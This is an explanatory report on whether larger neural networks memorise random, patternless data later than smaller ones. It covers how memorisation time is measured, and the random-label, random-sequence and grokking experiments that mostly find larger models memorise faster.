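# Delayed memorisation in larger models on data without learnable structure, and whether bigger networks overthink

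## What memorisation is and how its timing is measured

A neural network memorises a training example when it reproduces the example's label or continuation even though nobody could have inferred it from the other examples. Delayed memorisation means that a larger network needs more training than a smaller one to do this on the same data. Most measurements suggest that larger networks memorise sooner, as one would expect. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) found this in transformers (the network design behind today's language models) trained on random binary sequences. In *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) reported that larger transformers may memorise later when patterns in the data are weak or absent, which they call overthinking.

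The term "overthinking" combines a claim that larger models memorise unstructured data later with a suggested cause, which is that they first try to fit regularities that the data lack. This report calls the suggested cause the pattern-seeking explanation. It could be false even if the delay is real, since a larger model might memorise later for another reason, such as a badly chosen learning rate. Whether there is a delay at all depends on what one counts as memorised and how one measures the amount of training.

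### Training, updates and epochs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input into a score for each possible output. The network's size, written N, is its number of parameters. Training usually starts with random parameter values. The training program runs a small batch of examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct outputs low probability. It then works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers it. This procedure is called gradient descent. Each round of these changes is called an update, and the learning rate sets how large the steps are.

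An epoch is one complete pass through the training data. With 50,000 examples and batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 updates.

Language models are trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The target is the token that actually comes next. In image classification, the input is a picture and the target is its label. In both cases, the network either ranks the target first or does not.

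### The random-label experiment

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) is the standard demonstration that ordinary networks can memorise. The researchers replaced every training label in CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, with a random one. They then trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two well-known image-recognition designs, and two plain multi-layer networks with one and three hidden layers of 512 units. These networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters. The learning rate schedule and other settings were the same as for the true labels.

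All the networks fitted the random labels, with training accuracy of 100% for Inception and the three-layer network, 99.82% for AlexNet and 99.34% for the one-layer network. On test images they scored about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes, whereas Inception trained on the true labels under the same conditions scored 85.75%. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels there without retuning.

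They also randomised each label with only some probability, and the networks still fitted everything, though more slowly as the share of random labels rose. In other experiments they kept the labels and changed the images, either by rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way, rearranging each image differently, or replacing the images with random noise. The networks fitted these too. Fitting began earlier on the noise images than on real photographs with random labels. The researchers suggest this may be because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same class do. The time memorisation takes therefore depends on the inputs as well as on the number of random labels.

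Whether a network can memorise random labels also depends on the training settings. When Zhang and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, AlexNet failed to fit the random labels, though Inception and the plain networks still fitted them. When networks did fit the random labels, Zhang and colleagues describe the increase in training time as a small constant factor. A LessWrong essay on the experiment, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, gives the training time as 1.5 to 3.5 times that for true labels.

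Much of the later discussion of the experiment concerns generalisation, or performance on new examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) interprets the result as evidence that networks of this kind can express more than simple functions, because random labels did not leave them with a high training error. For the timing of memorisation, the experiment is useful mainly as a method. It does not show how size affects speed, because the networks differ in design and the largest has less than one and a half times as many parameters as the smallest.

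The method uses patternless data, meaning data whose targets are drawn at random, so that no rule shared between examples predicts them. The inputs can still be structured. For example, CIFAR10 with random labels is patternless even though its photographs are highly structured. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way while keeping the true labels does not make CIFAR10 patternless, because the same relation between pixels and classes still holds across all the images. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a string of independently drawn random tokens.

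### The share memorised and the time to reach it

Two measures recur in studies of timing, and both come from Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, who applied them to natural text. Let C be the set of training pairs (s, y), where s is an input and y its correct target. A model f has memorised a pair if it gives y a higher score than any other output. Exact memorisation is the share of pairs for which this holds:

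M(f) = (number of pairs in C that f has memorised) / (number of pairs in C)

Memorisation time, T(N, τ), is the least training a model with N parameters needs to reach M(f) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold such as 0.9. The unit of training can be epochs, updates or compute (the number of arithmetic operations). T also depends on the dataset, learning rate and batch size, which the notation omits.

Researchers set the threshold differently. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) record the first epoch at which training accuracy on random labels reaches 99%. Nguyen and colleagues track each of their 100,000 sequences and count it as memorised once the model correctly predicts 90% of its 100 bits. A 100% threshold would make little sense there, because the first few bits of a random sequence aren't enough to identify it among the 100,000, so even a model that had memorised every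 sequence would get some of those bits wrong.

M(f) is accuracy on the training data, as Tirumala and colleagues point out, and on natural text accuracy is weak evidence of memorisation. A model may complete a sentence correctly because the grammar, the topic or common knowledge leaves few alternatives. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a training text that states the value of 2 to the power of 100, which a model that can do arithmetic may produce without having stored it. They also tested how often models, given the first 32 tokens of a 64-token training passage, continue it exactly. As the training set grew, this rate fell and levelled off above zero, at almost the same rate as for passages outside the training set. For very large training sets, the models' general ability to predict text therefore accounts for the apparent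 recall.

Comparing model sizes makes this difficulty worse. Larger language models usually predict unseen text better, so their M(f) on natural text would rise faster even if they stored individual passages no faster than small models. Patternless data removes this advantage, because knowing the other examples does not help a model predict a randomly drawn target. Any accuracy above chance, beyond sampling luck, must come from the example itself.

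### What a model that has memorised nothing scores

Chance level depends on the number of possible targets. If V symbols are equally likely, a model that has learned only this distribution assigns each symbol probability 1/V and is right one time in V on average. That is 10% for ten random labels and 50% for random bits. A threshold of τ = 0.5 is well above chance on CIFAR10, but a model can reach it on binary sequences by guessing. If a model has memorised some bits and guesses the rest, 90% accuracy on binary data means it has memorised 80% of the bits and guessed half of the remaining 20% correctly.

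Networks of this kind usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which for one target is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The matching baseline for the loss, with p = 1/V, is log₂ V bits per token. In the experiments of Morris and colleagues on random tokens, V is 2,048, so a model that has learned only that all tokens are equally frequent has a loss of 11 bits per token. Each of their sequences is 64 tokens long and holds 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If training lowers the loss on these sequences to 5 bits per token, the reduction is 6 bits per token, or 384 bits per sequence, and all of it is memorisation because the tokens are random.

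Song and Ye, following Morris and colleagues, base a measure on the same subtraction. They sum log₂ V + log₂ p over n random labels. The total is zero if the model guesses uniformly and n log₂ V if it predicts every label correctly with full confidence. The largest total a model can reach estimates its capacity in bits.

Accuracy and bits need not rise together. A model that gives every correct bit of a binary sequence a probability of 0.51 has 100% accuracy, since the correct bit always ranks first, yet it has saved less than 0.03 bits per position. M(f) depends on which answer ranks first, but not by how large a margin. The choice between accuracy and loss could therefore change which of two models appears to memorise faster.

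A model may need training just to reach the baseline. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) repeatedly showed language models strings of random letters from a small alphabet, although the models' vocabularies contained tens of thousands of tokens or more. In most of the models, accuracy first rose to chance level for that alphabet and stayed there, then later climbed towards 100%. During the first stage, the models were learning which letters occur. They had not yet memorised any position in the string when they reached the plateau, but their loss was already far below that of a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary. For 26 equally likely letters, the plateau loss is log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. An accuracy threshold at or below the plateau therefore measures how fast a model learns letter frequencies.

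### How the threshold and the unit of time change the ranking

Even with sound data and a sensible baseline, the question of which model memorises first may have no single answer. The next table gives invented values of M(f) for a small and a large model trained on the same patternless data, with ten possible labels and the same batch size.

| Updates (invented) | Small model, M(f) | Large model, M(f) |
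|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 3,000 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4,000 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 8,000 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 20,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The large model starts slowly and finishes fast. Suppose also that it has three times as many parameters and that an update costs it three times as much computation, so that 1,000 updates cost the small model 1 unit of compute and the large model 3. Taking the first row in which each model reaches the threshold gives these memorisation times:

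| Threshold τ (invented data) | Small model | Large model | Large model, by updates | Large model, by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2,000 updates, 2 units | 3,000 updates, 9 units | later | later |
| 0.90 | 8,000 updates, 8 units | 4,000 updates, 12 units | earlier | later |
| 0.99 | 20,000 updates, 20 units | 5,000 updates, 15 units | earlier | earlier |

Every row describes the same two training runs. An experimenter who sets τ at 0.50 would report delayed memorisation, while one who sets it at 0.99 would report the opposite. At 0.90, the conclusion depends on the unit used to measure training time. Measuring in compute always puts the larger model at a disadvantage because each of its updates uses more compute, so a delay in compute alone is much weaker evidence of anything unusual than a delay in updates. Epochs and updates give the same ranking as long as both models use the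 same batch size. If the larger model uses smaller batches, it makes more updates per epoch, so those two units can also disagree.

Crossing curves also occur in practice. When Tirumala and colleagues trained models to fill in masked words in Wikipedia text, smaller models reached low thresholds sooner and larger models reached high thresholds sooner, with the order reversing between τ = 0.6 and τ = 0.7.

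Very high thresholds can also cause problems, because a curve can stay just below the threshold for a long time. In some of Song and Ye's runs, accuracy on held-out examples stayed above 98% for many epochs before it caught up with training accuracy. They set the threshold for held-out accuracy at 98% to avoid recording a long delay when the model was already almost fully accurate. They also exclude from their averages any run that does not reach its threshold within the training budget. If models of one size fail more often than others, the average time for that size covers only the quicker runs and is too short.

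When some examples appear more often than others, the time to memorise an example can be counted in training updates or in the number of times the model has seen it. Nguyen and colleagues sample sequences with very unequal frequencies and record both counts for each one. The model may memorise a rare sequence late in training but after seeing it only a few times.

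## The finding that larger transformers can memorise patternless data later

Panwar and colleagues trained transformer language models for several epochs and tracked which training sequences the models had memorised at each stage. Their paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It mainly covers the order in which models memorise different kinds of data, and the delay in larger models is one of several results.

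### Bursts, order and delay

Panwar and colleagues trained models on a mixture of several smaller datasets and found that the models memorised the different parts in separate bursts, in a consistent order. They suggest that each part has its own patterns and that models tend to learn some patterns before others. They report that memorisation is not adequately described as a steady gain of a few sequences per epoch, or as reproducing the most recently seen sequences and losing the rest. They conclude that the set of sequences a model has memorised at a given moment is not arbitrary.

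The bursts are weaker evidence for this than the order is, because the scoring method can produce a burst. Suppose a sequence counts as memorised only if the model gets 50 tokens in a row right, and its errors are independent. At 90% accuracy per token, the model completes about 0.5% of such sequences. At 95% it completes 8%, at 99% about 61%, and at 99.9% about 95%. A smooth improvement in accuracy therefore looks like a sudden jump. This scoring alone would not make one part of the data jump before another every time. But the parts of a mixture can differ in sequence length or vocabulary as well as in their patterns, and those differences could also produce a consistent order. An experimenter would have to hold these other properties fixed to show that patterns are responsible.

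Panwar and colleagues also find that easily learnable patterns tend to help a model with unseen data, while more complex patterns do not. For example, if every sequence ends by repeating its first token, a model that has learned this can finish new sequences too. A regularity that involves many tokens at once may hold among the training sequences only by accident, and then it does not help with new ones. The researchers seem to use "memorisation" for any reproduction of training data, even when the model relies on a general rule. Under the stricter definition used so far, completing a sequence using an easy pattern is not memorisation.

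Panwar and colleagues write that on datasets with weak or absent patterns, "larger models may delay memorization relative to smaller ones". Where patterns are weak but present, larger models predict better, which should raise their accuracy sooner, as it does on natural text. A delay on such data would therefore be more surprising than one on random data, but also harder to interpret.

The abstract does not give the model sizes, datasets, training settings, number of repeated runs or length of the delay. Readers cannot tell from it whether the larger models needed 5% more epochs than the smaller ones or five times as many, or whether the result held across runs with different random starting values. Panwar and colleagues state that their code is public, so other researchers can check these points.

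"Overthinking" has two other meanings in machine learning. Some researchers say that a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, overthinks when longer reasoning makes its answers worse. Others say that an image classifier overthinks when an early layer already supports the right answer but later layers replace it with a wrong one. Both meanings concern how much computation a trained network uses on a single input, whereas Panwar and colleagues are describing how much training a network needs. A model that overthinks in their sense need not overthink in either of the others.

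### Two published wordings

Microsoft Research added the paper by Panwar and colleagues to its website on 23 October 2025, with an abstract that differs from the one in the conference proceedings. In the Microsoft version, they write that on datasets with weak or absent patterns "models may delay memorization while seeking [patterns]". This sentence gives a cause for the delay but does not mention model size. The corresponding sentence in the proceedings compares larger models with smaller ones without giving a cause, although the paper's title and the word "overthinking" still imply one. The conference's page for the paper has the same wording as the proceedings.

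Even if all models search for patterns before they memorise, larger models might finish the search sooner and memorise first. If larger models do memorise later, that doesn't show they were searching, because the delay might have another cause.

The two sentences also need different comparisons. The Microsoft version leaves open what the delay is relative to. The most natural reading is that a model takes longer to memorise data without patterns than data with them, which an experimenter could test with a single model size. This does not always hold. In *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis that Panwar supervised, Álvarez Lucendo (2026) found conditions under which models memorise random tokens faster than natural language.

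The two versions also differ slightly in how they describe the bursts. Models learn patterns in a "predictable" order in the Microsoft version and in a "consistent" order in the proceedings. "Consistent" is the more modest word, since an order can repeat from run to run without being predictable in advance. The differences between the versions are poor evidence that the researchers dropped the claim about cause or added the one about size, because the date on the Microsoft page does not settle which wording they wrote first.

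Both versions include the word "may", which could mean that the delay appeared in only some experiments or that the researchers consider the result tentative. On either reading, they are claiming that larger models sometimes memorise patternless data later, which can be true despite much contrary evidence. Nguyen and colleagues' finding that larger models memorise random binary sequences sooner is compatible with this claim, though it would refute the claim that larger models are always later.

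### Testing the claim about size

To test the claim about size, an experimenter would train models of several sizes on the same patternless data with the same batch size. The claim would be supported if the larger models needed more updates to memorise a given share of the data. The result would be convincing if it held at several memorisation thresholds and in repeated runs, and if the experimenter had chosen a suitable learning rate for each size, since a rate that suits one size can be wrong for another. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, used a single rate for all sizes, and their largest models failed to converge.

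The scoring method also affects the measured memorisation time. Song and Ye trained transformers of different widths on random labels with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off part of the network at each update. They computed training accuracy from the batches during each epoch, with dropout on. When they instead scored the same networks at the end of each epoch with dropout off, memorisation times were two to fourteen times shorter, and the change was largest for the narrowest networks.

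A difference of that size could create a delay or hide one. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a narrow network takes 280 epochs to memorise the data by the first method and a wide one takes 100. If the second method divides the narrow network's time by 14 and the wide network's by 2, the times become 20 and 50 epochs, so the wide network now memorises later, even though the data and training are the same. This doesn't suggest that Panwar and colleagues' result arose this way, but readers need to know how they scored memorisation before comparing their result with others.

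The claim is only that larger transformers may memorise patternless data later, so experiments on other data or with other kinds of transformer cannot refute it, although enough of them without a delay would show that the delay is rare. The decisive test is to repeat the original experiment. If the delay disappears when other researchers use new random starting values, it was probably noise. If it disappears only when they tune the learning rate for each size, it was real under the original settings but was not caused by size alone.

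### Testing the claim about cause

The pattern-seeking explanation requires a clear account of what patterns a model could find in random data. Any finite sample contains accidental regularities. Suppose a model has to predict 10,000 random digits in its training data. For each one, it looks at the digits just before it and chooses the digit that most often followed them in training. The table gives the expected accuracy of this method.

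| Preceding digits used | Average occurrences of each possible context | Accuracy on the training data | Accuracy on new random data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | about 12% | 10% |
| 2 | 100 | about 15% | 10% |
| 3 | 10 | about 27% | 10% |
| 4 | 1 | about 68% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.1 | about 96% | 10% |

When the method uses one or two preceding digits, it resembles a search for patterns, since it applies each rule to hundreds or thousands of positions. It gains almost nothing, because the rules reflect only small imbalances in the sample. When it uses five digits, most contexts in the data occur only once, so the method amounts to a list of the training data. Accuracy on new data stays at chance regardless of how many digits it uses.

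A network that kept to short contexts for a long time would therefore memorise late. This is one way to make the pattern-seeking explanation precise, but it would explain a delay in larger models only if they kept to short contexts for more updates than smaller ones do. They might, since a larger network can represent more candidate rules and so has more to try, but it might also get through the useless rules faster. Neither version of the abstract describes a measurement of this search. The bursts in mixed data indirectly support the idea that patterns affect when a model memorises, but they concern the order in which one model learns different data, not how models of different sizes compare.

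A network whose learning rate is too low will also stay near chance, so a period of near-chance accuracy is not evidence of a search either. The content of the wrong answers would distinguish a search from slow learning. An experimenter could take the positions that a model has not yet memorised and check how often it predicts the digit that most often followed the preceding one or two digits in training. If larger models followed these short rules more closely and for longer than smaller models did, and began to memorise only when the agreement fell, that would directly support the explanation. If their predictions during the delay had no such structure, this version of the explanation would be wrong, though a search for some other kind of pattern would remain possible.

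Another test is to change the data. An experimenter could build sequences in which half the tokens follow a simple rule and the other half are random, then compare memorisation of the random half with memorisation of fully random sequences that contain the same number of random tokens. If the larger model is delayed because it searches for patterns, a findable rule should shorten the delay, provided that finding the rule ends the search. A delay of the same length in both cases would point to a cause that does not depend on patterns. So would removing the delay by changing only the learning rate, unless the new rate also shortened the period in which the model's predictions followed the short rules.

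## Experiments that train models of several sizes on random data

In 2026, two groups tested the claim about size by measuring how quickly transformers of many sizes memorised random data. Larger models were usually faster in both studies, though neither group repeated the experiment of Panwar and colleagues.

### Random binary sequences

Nguyen and colleagues trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits to predict each bit from the bits before it. A transformer contains attention layers, which collect information from earlier positions in the sequence, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Some models had 12 layers of each kind, like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Others had one attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network. The researchers varied the size of both designs by changing the number and width of the attention heads,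 which are parallel units within an attention layer.

They ranked the sequences and drew the sequence of rank k with probability proportional to 1/k, so the first appeared 1,000 times as often as the thousandth. At any given rank, larger models generally reached the 90% accuracy threshold after fewer updates. Each sequence appeared equally often, on average, in every model's training, so the larger models also needed fewer appearances of it.

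Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. The 100,000 sequences hold 10 million bits, so a model with a million parameters could store only 5,000 to 10,000 of them, however long it trained. Comparing speed therefore makes sense only for sequences that both models eventually memorise.

A further experiment used 10,000 sequences drawn with equal probability. After 100,000 updates, the larger models again had lower loss and higher accuracy. This is weaker evidence about learning speed, because it compares the models at the end of training, when the smallest ones may have run out of capacity.

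The trend did not hold at the top of the range. Besides the models that failed to converge, the largest 12-layer models had a higher loss than mid-sized ones. Nguyen and colleagues attributed this to untuned training settings. An experimenter who tested only the upper end of this range with the same settings would have seen larger models do worse on patternless data.

### Meta-memorisation

Extra capacity explains why a larger model can store more, but not why it needs fewer presentations of each sequence. Nguyen and colleagues start their explanation from the finding that, within a single training run, rare sequences needed fewer presentations than common ones. A model memorises the most common sequences near the start of training and the rare ones later, after memorising many others. The researchers infer that memorising random sequences makes a model quicker at memorising new ones, an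 effect they call meta-memorisation.

They tested this by replacing all the sequences with new random ones after 40,000 updates. Accuracy fell to chance at once, then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start of training. The old sequences carried no information about the new ones, so the models must have kept something more general than the stored bits. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new sequences after a single presentation.

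The researchers describe the speed-up with a power law. Let r(t) be the number of bits of a sequence that one presentation stores at update t, and let R(t) be the sum of r up to that point. If p_k is the probability of drawing the sequence of rank k, the model has stored about p_k R(t) bits of it by update t. It memorises the sequence at the update τ_k when this reaches 100 bits:

p_k R(τ_k) ≈ 100

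The number of presentations needed, n_k, fell with rank roughly as k^(−α). The exponent α was about 0.7 in the 12-layer models and 0.85 in the one-layer models, whatever their size. Since presentations accumulate in proportion to p_k, and p_k is proportional to 1/k, the time τ_k grows as n_k / p_k, or k^(1−α). If r(t) grows as t^β, then R(t) grows as t^(β+1). The equation above holds at every rank only if (1 − α)(β + 1) = 1, which gives

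β = α / (1 − α)

This is about 2.3 for α = 0.7 and about 5.7 for α = 0.85. The next table uses α = 0.7 and an invented starting value of 2,000 presentations for the most common sequence.

| Rank of sequence | Presentations needed | Time of memorisation, relative to rank 1 | Bits stored per presentation at that time, relative to rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | about 400 | 2.0 | 5 |
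| 100 | about 80 | 4.0 | 25 |
| 1,000 | about 16 | 7.9 | 126 |

The thousandth sequence is 1,000 times rarer than the first, but the model takes only eight times as long to memorise it, because by then the model stores 126 times as much from each presentation.

The speed-up stops at some rank, beyond which n_k no longer falls, and this cutoff comes at a higher rank in larger models. Suppose a small and a large model both follow the table, but n_k levels off at rank 100 in the small model and at rank 1,000 in the large one. For the thousandth sequence, the small model needs about 80 presentations and the large one about 16, so the small model takes five times as many updates. Both models have the same exponent, and the larger one is faster on rare sequences because its speed-up lasts longer. It may also be faster on common sequences, but the comparison of exponents would not show this because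 the researchers first rescaled each model's curve by its own starting value.

The rate r(t) is inferred from memorisation times, and the calculation ignores forgetting, although the models forgot the original sequences after the switch. The pattern could also have a simpler cause than steady improvement. If a model stored nothing for a fixed number of updates and then started storing quickly, it would memorise all the common sequences at about the same time. The number of presentations needed would then fall as 1/k (α = 1) before levelling off. A constant rate from the start would give α = 0. The measured values of 0.7 and 0.85 are closer to the sudden start, so a one-off start-up period may account for much of the effect. Under either explanation, larger models have the advantage, and nothing in these results suggests that searching for patterns delays them longer than smaller ones.

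### What a model reuses when the data changes

To find the reusable part of their one-layer models, Nguyen and colleagues took a model that had forgotten the first set of sequences after training on the second. They restored the feed-forward weights they had saved before the switch to the second set and kept the newer attention weights. This hybrid predicted the first set better than chance, so the feed-forward network held much of the information about particular sequences.

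When Nguyen and colleagues gave a model 1,000 sequences it had never seen, a simple classifier could identify the sequence from the attention layer's output with over 80% accuracy, even early in training. Accuracy from the feed-forward output stayed well below 50%. When the researchers held the attention weights at zero, models failed to learn the sequences. They conclude that attention learns to tell any sequences apart, which makes it easier for the feed-forward network to store new ones.

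They built a simplified associative memory to show how this could make larger models faster. An associative memory retrieves a stored item from part of it. Theirs keeps a list of recent training sequences and drops the oldest when the list is full. It predicts a bit in these steps:

1. A matrix B compresses each stored sequence into H numbers, called its key. H stands for the number of attention heads and is much smaller than the length of a sequence.
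2. A matrix A compresses the bits seen so far into another H numbers, called the query.
3. The memory compares the query q with each key and gives stored sequence i the weight exp(η q·key_i), divided by the sum of these terms over all stored sequences. A larger η concentrates the weight on the best match.
4. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is the total weight of the stored sequences that have a 1 in that position.

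Training adjusts only A and B. At first the compression is poor, so different sequences have similar keys and the memory confuses them. As A and B improve, retrieval becomes more accurate, and the improvement carries over to sequences added to the list later. In simulations with 500 random sequences of 50 bits, accuracy recovered after a switch faster than it had first risen, and the recovery was steeper with more heads. The researchers attribute the advantage of larger transformers to their additional heads, which let more information through to the memory.

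The simulation shows that such a bottleneck is enough to produce both effects. It can't show how gradient descent stores a sequence in feed-forward weights, because the list stores each sequence perfectly in one step. It also can't show overthinking, because it can predict only by looking up stored sequences.

### Memorisation time on random labels

Song and Ye measured memorisation time more systematically, in transformers with two layers and one attention head. They trained models of 44 widths, from about 17,000 to 2.2 million parameters, on datasets of ten sizes, with ten random starting points for each combination. Each training example consisted of four random tokens and a random label. Of these 4,400 runs, 3,324 reached 99% training accuracy within the limit of 5,000 epochs.

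Smaller models took longer on every dataset. The time depended mainly on how much of a model's capacity the data would fill. If K is the number of bits in the labels, P the number of parameters and C the capacity per parameter, which the researchers estimated at 0.785 bits, this fraction is f = K / (C P). Their measurements roughly followed a single curve:

T_mem ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 f) epochs

One dataset has 6,328 examples with 115 possible labels, so K = 6,328 × log₂ 115, or about 43,300 bits. A network of width 64 has about 146,000 parameters, which gives f ≈ 0.38 and a predicted time of about 800 epochs. A network of width 216 has about 1.54 million, which gives f ≈ 0.036 and about 18 epochs. Separate runs at these two widths took an average of 814 and 17 epochs. The larger network had about 11 times as many parameters but needed 48 times fewer epochs, so it also used much less compute.

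The larger model's advantage becomes small once both models have plenty of spare capacity. Doubling the larger network again would halve f to 0.018, and the formula gives about 15 epochs instead of 18. That saves less than a fifth of the epochs but roughly doubles the computation per epoch. In this range, a modest slowdown from some other cause could make the larger model need more epochs than the smaller one.

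Song and Ye also tried three learning rates at each of these widths, with two runs per setting. The table shows the average number of epochs needed to reach 99% training accuracy.

| Learning rate | Width 64 | Width 216 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,507 | 120.5 |
| 0.0003 | 558 | 42 |
| 0.001 | 814 | 17 |

The best of the three rates was different for each network, but the larger network at its worst rate was still more than four times faster than the smaller one at its best, so no choice among these rates would reverse the order. Scoring accuracy with dropout off would not reverse it either. Doing so reduced the number of epochs by a factor of 2 to 14. Even after dividing the smaller network's count by 14 and the larger one's by only 2, the smaller network needs 58 epochs and the larger one 8.5.

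In an additional analysis, memorisation time depended less steeply on model size when every update used the whole dataset, but larger models were still faster. The exponent that multiplies f was 7.2, compared with 17.6 for small batches.

Song and Ye suggest that examples interfere with one another because they share parameters. In their simplified theory, preserving one stored example blocks a fraction c/P of any new update, so after n stored examples a fraction (1 − c/P)^n, or about e^(−nc/P), of the update survives. They set c to one less than the number of possible labels. For the dataset above, about 0.7% of an update then survives in the network of width 64 and about 63% in the network of width 216. The theory thus predicts a large advantage for the bigger network, roughly as large as the one they observed. But they made this comparison after seeing the measurements, and they have not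 measured how much of an update each stored example blocks.

Excluding unfinished runs matters most for models close to their capacity. At width 56 on the same dataset, the formula gives about 2,700 epochs, but two runs with a higher limit took 10,416 and 11,724. At width 52, neither of two runs finished within 30,000 epochs. The formula understates the time these small networks need.

In an earlier experiment with random labels, *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) also found that larger transformers memorised more of a set of 12,769 examples. This supports the link between size and capacity, but the experiment did not measure how quickly the models memorised, so it does not test for a delay.

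### When memorisation overtakes generalisation

Song and Ye measured memorisation time to explain grokking, in which a network generalises only after it has fitted its training data, often long after. They studied grokking in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime p, like hours on a clock. With p = 7, for example, 3 divided by 2 is 5, because 2 × 5 = 10, which wraps around to 3. The networks trained on half of the division problems for a given p. The generalisation time, T_gen, is the first epoch at which accuracy on the other half reaches 99%.

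Generalisation time and memorisation time (T_mem) both fall as networks grow, but T_mem falls more steeply. For p = 113, the fitted curves give a generalisation time of about 170 epochs at 150,000 parameters and a memorisation time of about 880 epochs. A network of that size should therefore learn the rule before it could memorise the answers. The curves meet at about 240,000 parameters and 100 epochs, and just above that size memorisation is faster.

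In *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds* (listed at ICML 2026), Song and Ye place the start of grokking close to this crossing. In a fuller version of the paper, they define this starting point as the smallest network that fits its training data before generalising in all ten runs. Across ten primes, the size of this network rose and fell almost exactly with the crossing but was typically about 32% smaller. Some networks with enough capacity to memorise the data still generalised without delay, so capacity alone does not determine when grokking starts.

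Many of the delays were tiny. For p = 113, all ten runs at about 138,000 parameters met the definition, but the shortest delay was two epochs. The generalisation curve may also be specific to these transformers. Doubling their number of parameters roughly halved T_gen. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* reports a smaller effect for plain multi-layer networks on modular arithmetic, where doubling the width shortened the time to generalise by a factor of about 1.2.

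These results are some evidence against the pattern-seeking explanation. If larger networks searched for patterns first and memorised only when the search failed, they should be more likely than smaller ones to find the division rule before fitting the training data. In Song and Ye's experiments, smaller networks found the rule first, while larger ones fitted the training data first. The evidence is indirect because modular division has a rule that is hard to find, and a larger network might still search for easier patterns.

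The one sign of a slowdown with size came from modular division, on which Song and Ye trained networks up to width 1,000. At a fixed learning rate, the widest networks took longer both to fit the training data and to generalise. The main measurements on random labels stopped at width 256, so they do not show whether larger networks would keep their advantage at the widths where training on division began to slow down.

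### Random labels and random pixels in image classification

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, varied the size of both the network and the dataset. They trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole picture, on between 3,125 and 50,000 CIFAR10 images, either with random labels or with every image replaced by random pixels. They compared eight widths, the largest 128 times the smallest, and adjusted the learning rate for width using a standard method called maximal-update parameterisation.

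Attri and Guth used these widths to find which networks could memorise a dataset within 100 epochs. With random labels, doubling the dataset required about 1.3 times the width. A network that fails within 100 epochs may be too small or merely slow, so this result does not separate capacity from speed. They report memorisation times only for the network with four times the base width, so the study cannot show whether larger networks memorise sooner.

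Its main result on timing concerns the size of the dataset. Each image appears once per epoch, so the number of epochs equals the number of presentations per image. This number fell as the dataset grew, even for random labels and random pixels, where no image helps a network predict another's label. With a fixed batch size of 108 and a fixed learning rate, the time to 95% training accuracy approximately followed

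t = a + b/n epochs

where n is the number of images. For random labels, a was about 35 and b about 75,000. The formula gives about 59 presentations per image for 3,125 images and about 36 for 50,000. In updates the order reverses, with about 1,700 for the small dataset and 17,000 for the large one.

The value of b was nearly the same for true labels, random labels and random pixels, between 72,000 and 78,000. Multiplying the formula by n/108, the number of updates per epoch, turns the second term into a constant of about 670 to 720 updates. The network may need this many updates to get started, whatever the data, and each epoch contains more updates when the dataset is larger. If so, the number of presentations could fall even if learning one random example did not help the network learn another. Attri and Guth do not identify a cause, and they ran each setting only once.

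They also increased the batch size and learning rate in proportion to the dataset, which kept the number of updates per epoch roughly constant. With random labels, the number of presentations still fell. A start-up period remains possible, because a higher learning rate could shorten it. With random pixels, the networks trained on a quarter or more of the full dataset failed to memorise their training data completely within 100 epochs. Networks had memorised the same data with the original settings, so changing the batch size and learning rate was enough to cause the failure.

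### What could explain the disagreement

The next table compares the three studies that measured memorisation times.

| Study | Architecture | Data | Range of sizes | Unit of time | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Transformers with 12 layers or one | 100,000 random 100-bit sequences, with unequal frequencies | Up to 57 million parameters in the one-layer design | Updates and presentations | 0.001 at every size | Larger models faster, but the very largest trained poorly |
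| Song and Ye | Two-layer transformers | About 4,700 to 9,600 random inputs with random labels | About 17,000 to 2.2 million parameters | Epochs | 0.001 at every size, with three rates compared at two sizes | Larger models faster |
| Attri and Guth | Convolutional networks | 3,125 to 50,000 images with random labels or random pixels | Eight widths, but times for only one | Epochs, equal to presentations | Adjusted for width | Fewer presentations on larger datasets, with no comparison of speed by network size |

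Nguyen and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next token on patternless data and counted time in updates, and their larger models still memorised faster. These features, even together, are not enough to produce a delay, so they do not explain the disagreement with Panwar and colleagues. Unequal example frequencies do not explain the larger models' advantage either, because Song and Ye found the same advantage when every example appeared once per epoch.

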